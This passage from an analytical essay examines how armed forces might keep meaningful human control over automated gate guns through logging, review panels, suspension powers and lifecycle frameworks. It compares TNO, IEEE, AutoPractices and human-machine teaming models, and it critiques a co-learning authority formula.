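The unit should also record the software version, so that nobody mixes cases from before and after an update. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends a recorder like an airliner's "black box", although it could send the data over a network to storage elsewhere. It also recommends recording events from the viewpoint of the people involved, as well as the technical data. A short interview on the same day would capture the guard's view. The screen log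 shows that he didn't open the camera picture, but he may be the only person who knows that the picture usually takes too long to load.

The project, based at the University of Southern Denmark, collected 54 sets of practices from 49 specialists through surveys, interviews and workshops. It recommends that a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts review a system after use. The panel would compare the results with the risks officials accepted beforehand, then record whether to keep using the system, update it, pause it or withdraw it. The specialists also want reviewers to retest a system after updates, and trainers to adapt their courses. Adapting the courses would fill the gap in the Pentagon's rules on retraining.

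But a panel that meets once a month cannot stop a dangerous gun between meetings. A workable division would let the guard switch the guns off at once without asking permission, and let the base commander keep them off during an investigation. After a suspension for misidentification, only the panel should be able to approve their return, because the base commander is under pressure to protect the gate and should not be the only judge of whether the guns are safe. Neither Heijnen and colleagues nor the AutoPractices Project assigns these powers in such detail, and a real unit might need to divide them differently.

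Recording is also only part of the work. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a British defence research paper by Boardman and McNeish, lists analysing critical incidents, checking compliance, and reporting failures and misuse among the ways to control a system after deployment. They also want armed forces to reassess a system when they connect it to others. If the base later linked its guns to a city-wide camera network, the earlier 300 clean cases would be weak evidence of how the combined system would behave.

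### Stages, patterns and co-learning

Several methods related to TNO's divide up the problem in other ways. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), from the international engineers' association IEEE, is meant to help people identify technical, legal and ethical questions throughout the life of an autonomous military system. It divides that life into nine stages, which may overlap: the period before development, research and development, procurement, testing, training and human–system integration, political and strategic considerations, operational command, tactical use, and finally review, reuse or retirement.

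The IEEE framework's nine stages are better than TNO's four loops for finding out who should have made a decision, though the loops show more clearly where reports of an error should go. Procurement, for example, has its own IEEE stage, but a reader could easily overlook it in TNO's loops. If the official who buys the guns does not secure the right to read their logs, the unit may have no record to review. The AutoPractices Project organised its 54 sets of practices by the IEEE stages, which is some evidence that people find the stages useful, but not that using them prevents accidents.

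van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, look more closely at the operator's job. They describe five patterns of control and what each requires of the people in charge. The gate examples in this table are invented.

| Pattern | At the gate | What the people need |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | The guard orders each shot | An accurate picture of the present situation |
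| Distributed real-time control | One guard watches the road, another the target zone | A complete picture between them |
| Prior control | The guard arms guns that follow a fixed rule | The ability to imagine what may happen later |
| Goal-based control | The guard tells the guns to protect the gate | The same, plus an understanding of how the software pursues a goal |
| Human–machine teaming | Guard and guns adjust their shares of the work as they go | Justified trust, built up over time |

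When the guard arms the guns instead of judging drivers, he shifts from real-time towards prior control. He needs less skill at reading a driver's behaviour and more at imagining who might drive through the checkpoint without stopping. In an example from van Diggelen and colleagues, a person plans a drone's route to avoid sacred buildings, but a funeral procession appears along the way. The person failed to foresee it and may have lost meaningful control, even though the drone followed its instructions exactly.

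They suggest prior or goal-based control when events move too fast for people, and more direct control when the situation is risky and hard to predict. Both conditions hold at the base gate, so the patterns do not settle what the guard should do. They do suggest why the checkpoint might help. Prior control requires a predictable situation, and stopping ordinary traffic before it enters the approach makes the situation near the guns easier to predict. The patterns are a conceptual proposal, illustrated with real and fictional weapons but not tested in an experiment. Van Diggelen and colleagues also judge that teaming, their fifth pattern, is beyond current AI.

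Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, are interested in how a person and an AI system change each other. In their model, the person learns from the software's explanations, the software learns from the person's corrections, and its authority grows or shrinks as they go. The model tracks six quantities over time, including the person's expertise, the software's competence, trust and mental workload. With the settings they chose, the software's authority changes at a rate of

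0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

They ran the model on one imaginary case, in which planners have an hour to decide whether a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city would do too much harm to civilians. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so the software's authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. For the first half hour, the planners and the software learn from each other. Then trust collapses, the software abruptly loses its authority, and the planners have to delay, abandon or revise the attack. The score that weighs military advantage against civilian harm is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour.

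Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective, partly because it behaves as expected under military doctrine. This is weak evidence, since they built those expectations into the equations. The equation for authority may also fail to do what they intend, which is to lower authority whenever uncertainty jumps. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, as the other quantities seem to, then even at maximum uncertainty the starting values give a change in authority of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.25 = 0.0175. Authority would keep rising until trust or shared awareness fell, unless another part of the model prevented this. A base that copied the formula could therefore give its guns more freedom while the situation was highly uncertain.

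Maathuis and Cools cite a 2025 experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues that tested the general idea of co-learning by having people work with a robot on urban search and rescue tasks. Structured learning exercises helped people understand the robot, but better understanding did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Similarly, a guard at the gate who can explain the guns perfectly in a classroom may still misidentify cars.

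The complete TNO method is still a proposal. Heijnen and colleagues write that they are preparing it for realistic cases so they can refine and test its methods. The AutoPractices toolkit is expert opinion, although armed forces already apply many of its practices to other equipment. A useful trial of either would compare similar units with and without it, and measure how long each unit takes to find and correct a fault the researchers planted.

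### Secrecy, rare attacks and unwelcome news

Feedback can fail to move between loops when people don't share what they know. Heijnen and colleagues want lawyers, manufacturers, campaigners and perhaps even local citizens to take part. They admit that some will want to protect their independence or keep information confidential, and that others will lack the time and money. Schraagen describes a coalition commander who must decide whether to use a system that another country developed. Experts assure him that its makers tested it thoroughly, but he may not learn under what conditions.

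The base could let reviewers with security clearances see everything and give outsiders only the counts. That would help, but even the counts may be sensitive. For example, a figure showing that the guns miss one attack in ten would interest attackers as well as campaigners.

A second objection is that the most important events are rare. The unit may see only a handful of real attacks in a year, too few to estimate how many it would miss. It can simulate more, but the result depends on how well the simulation imitates attackers who are trying to do something new. Schraagen thinks the number and variety of test scenarios should increase with the risk, which is sensible, but the unit still would not know when it had tested enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000, the unit would need about 30,000 cases without a mistake. At 500 cars a day it could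 collect that many in two months, but nearly all would be innocent cars, which provide almost no evidence about missed attacks.

Reviewers also need to know what each car really was. If a car stops at the gate and a guard searches it, they can usually find out. But if it turns away, nobody may learn whether the driver was an attacker who lost his nerve or a visitor who took a wrong turning. Reviewers should mark such cases "unknown" and not count them as correct. If nine of the 200 cases are known errors and another ten are unknown, the true number of errors is between nine and 19, or 4.5 to 9.5 per cent. The problem would be much worse for a weapon that attacks out of sight, because there may be no search afterwards.

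The hardest objection to answer is that institutions may collect bad news and then ignore it. Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on cooperation and openness, which are rare in practice, as Argyris would have expected. The AutoPractices Project similarly argues that documentation reduces risk only in an organisation that values honest feedback. Automatic logging helps a little, because the guard does not have to report his own mistakes, but somebody still has to read the log and act on it, as the USS Gettysburg case showed.

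TNO's diagram has arrows running from operation out to governance, but the method does not require anyone in governance to reply. Hawley found the same gap in the US Army's handling of Patriot's test results. The base could reduce this risk by agreeing on its response before the guns enter service. For instance, nine errors in 200 cases might require a review within a week and a written answer from the designers within a month. People would find it harder to dismiss nine errors as bad luck if everyone had already agreed that nine was too many.

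Such an agreement also has to account for continuing attacks. A commander who suspends the guns while car bombs are still coming may lose people at the gate that night, whereas misidentifying another driver is only a probability. He is much more likely to suspend them if the unit has already practised another way of guarding the gate.
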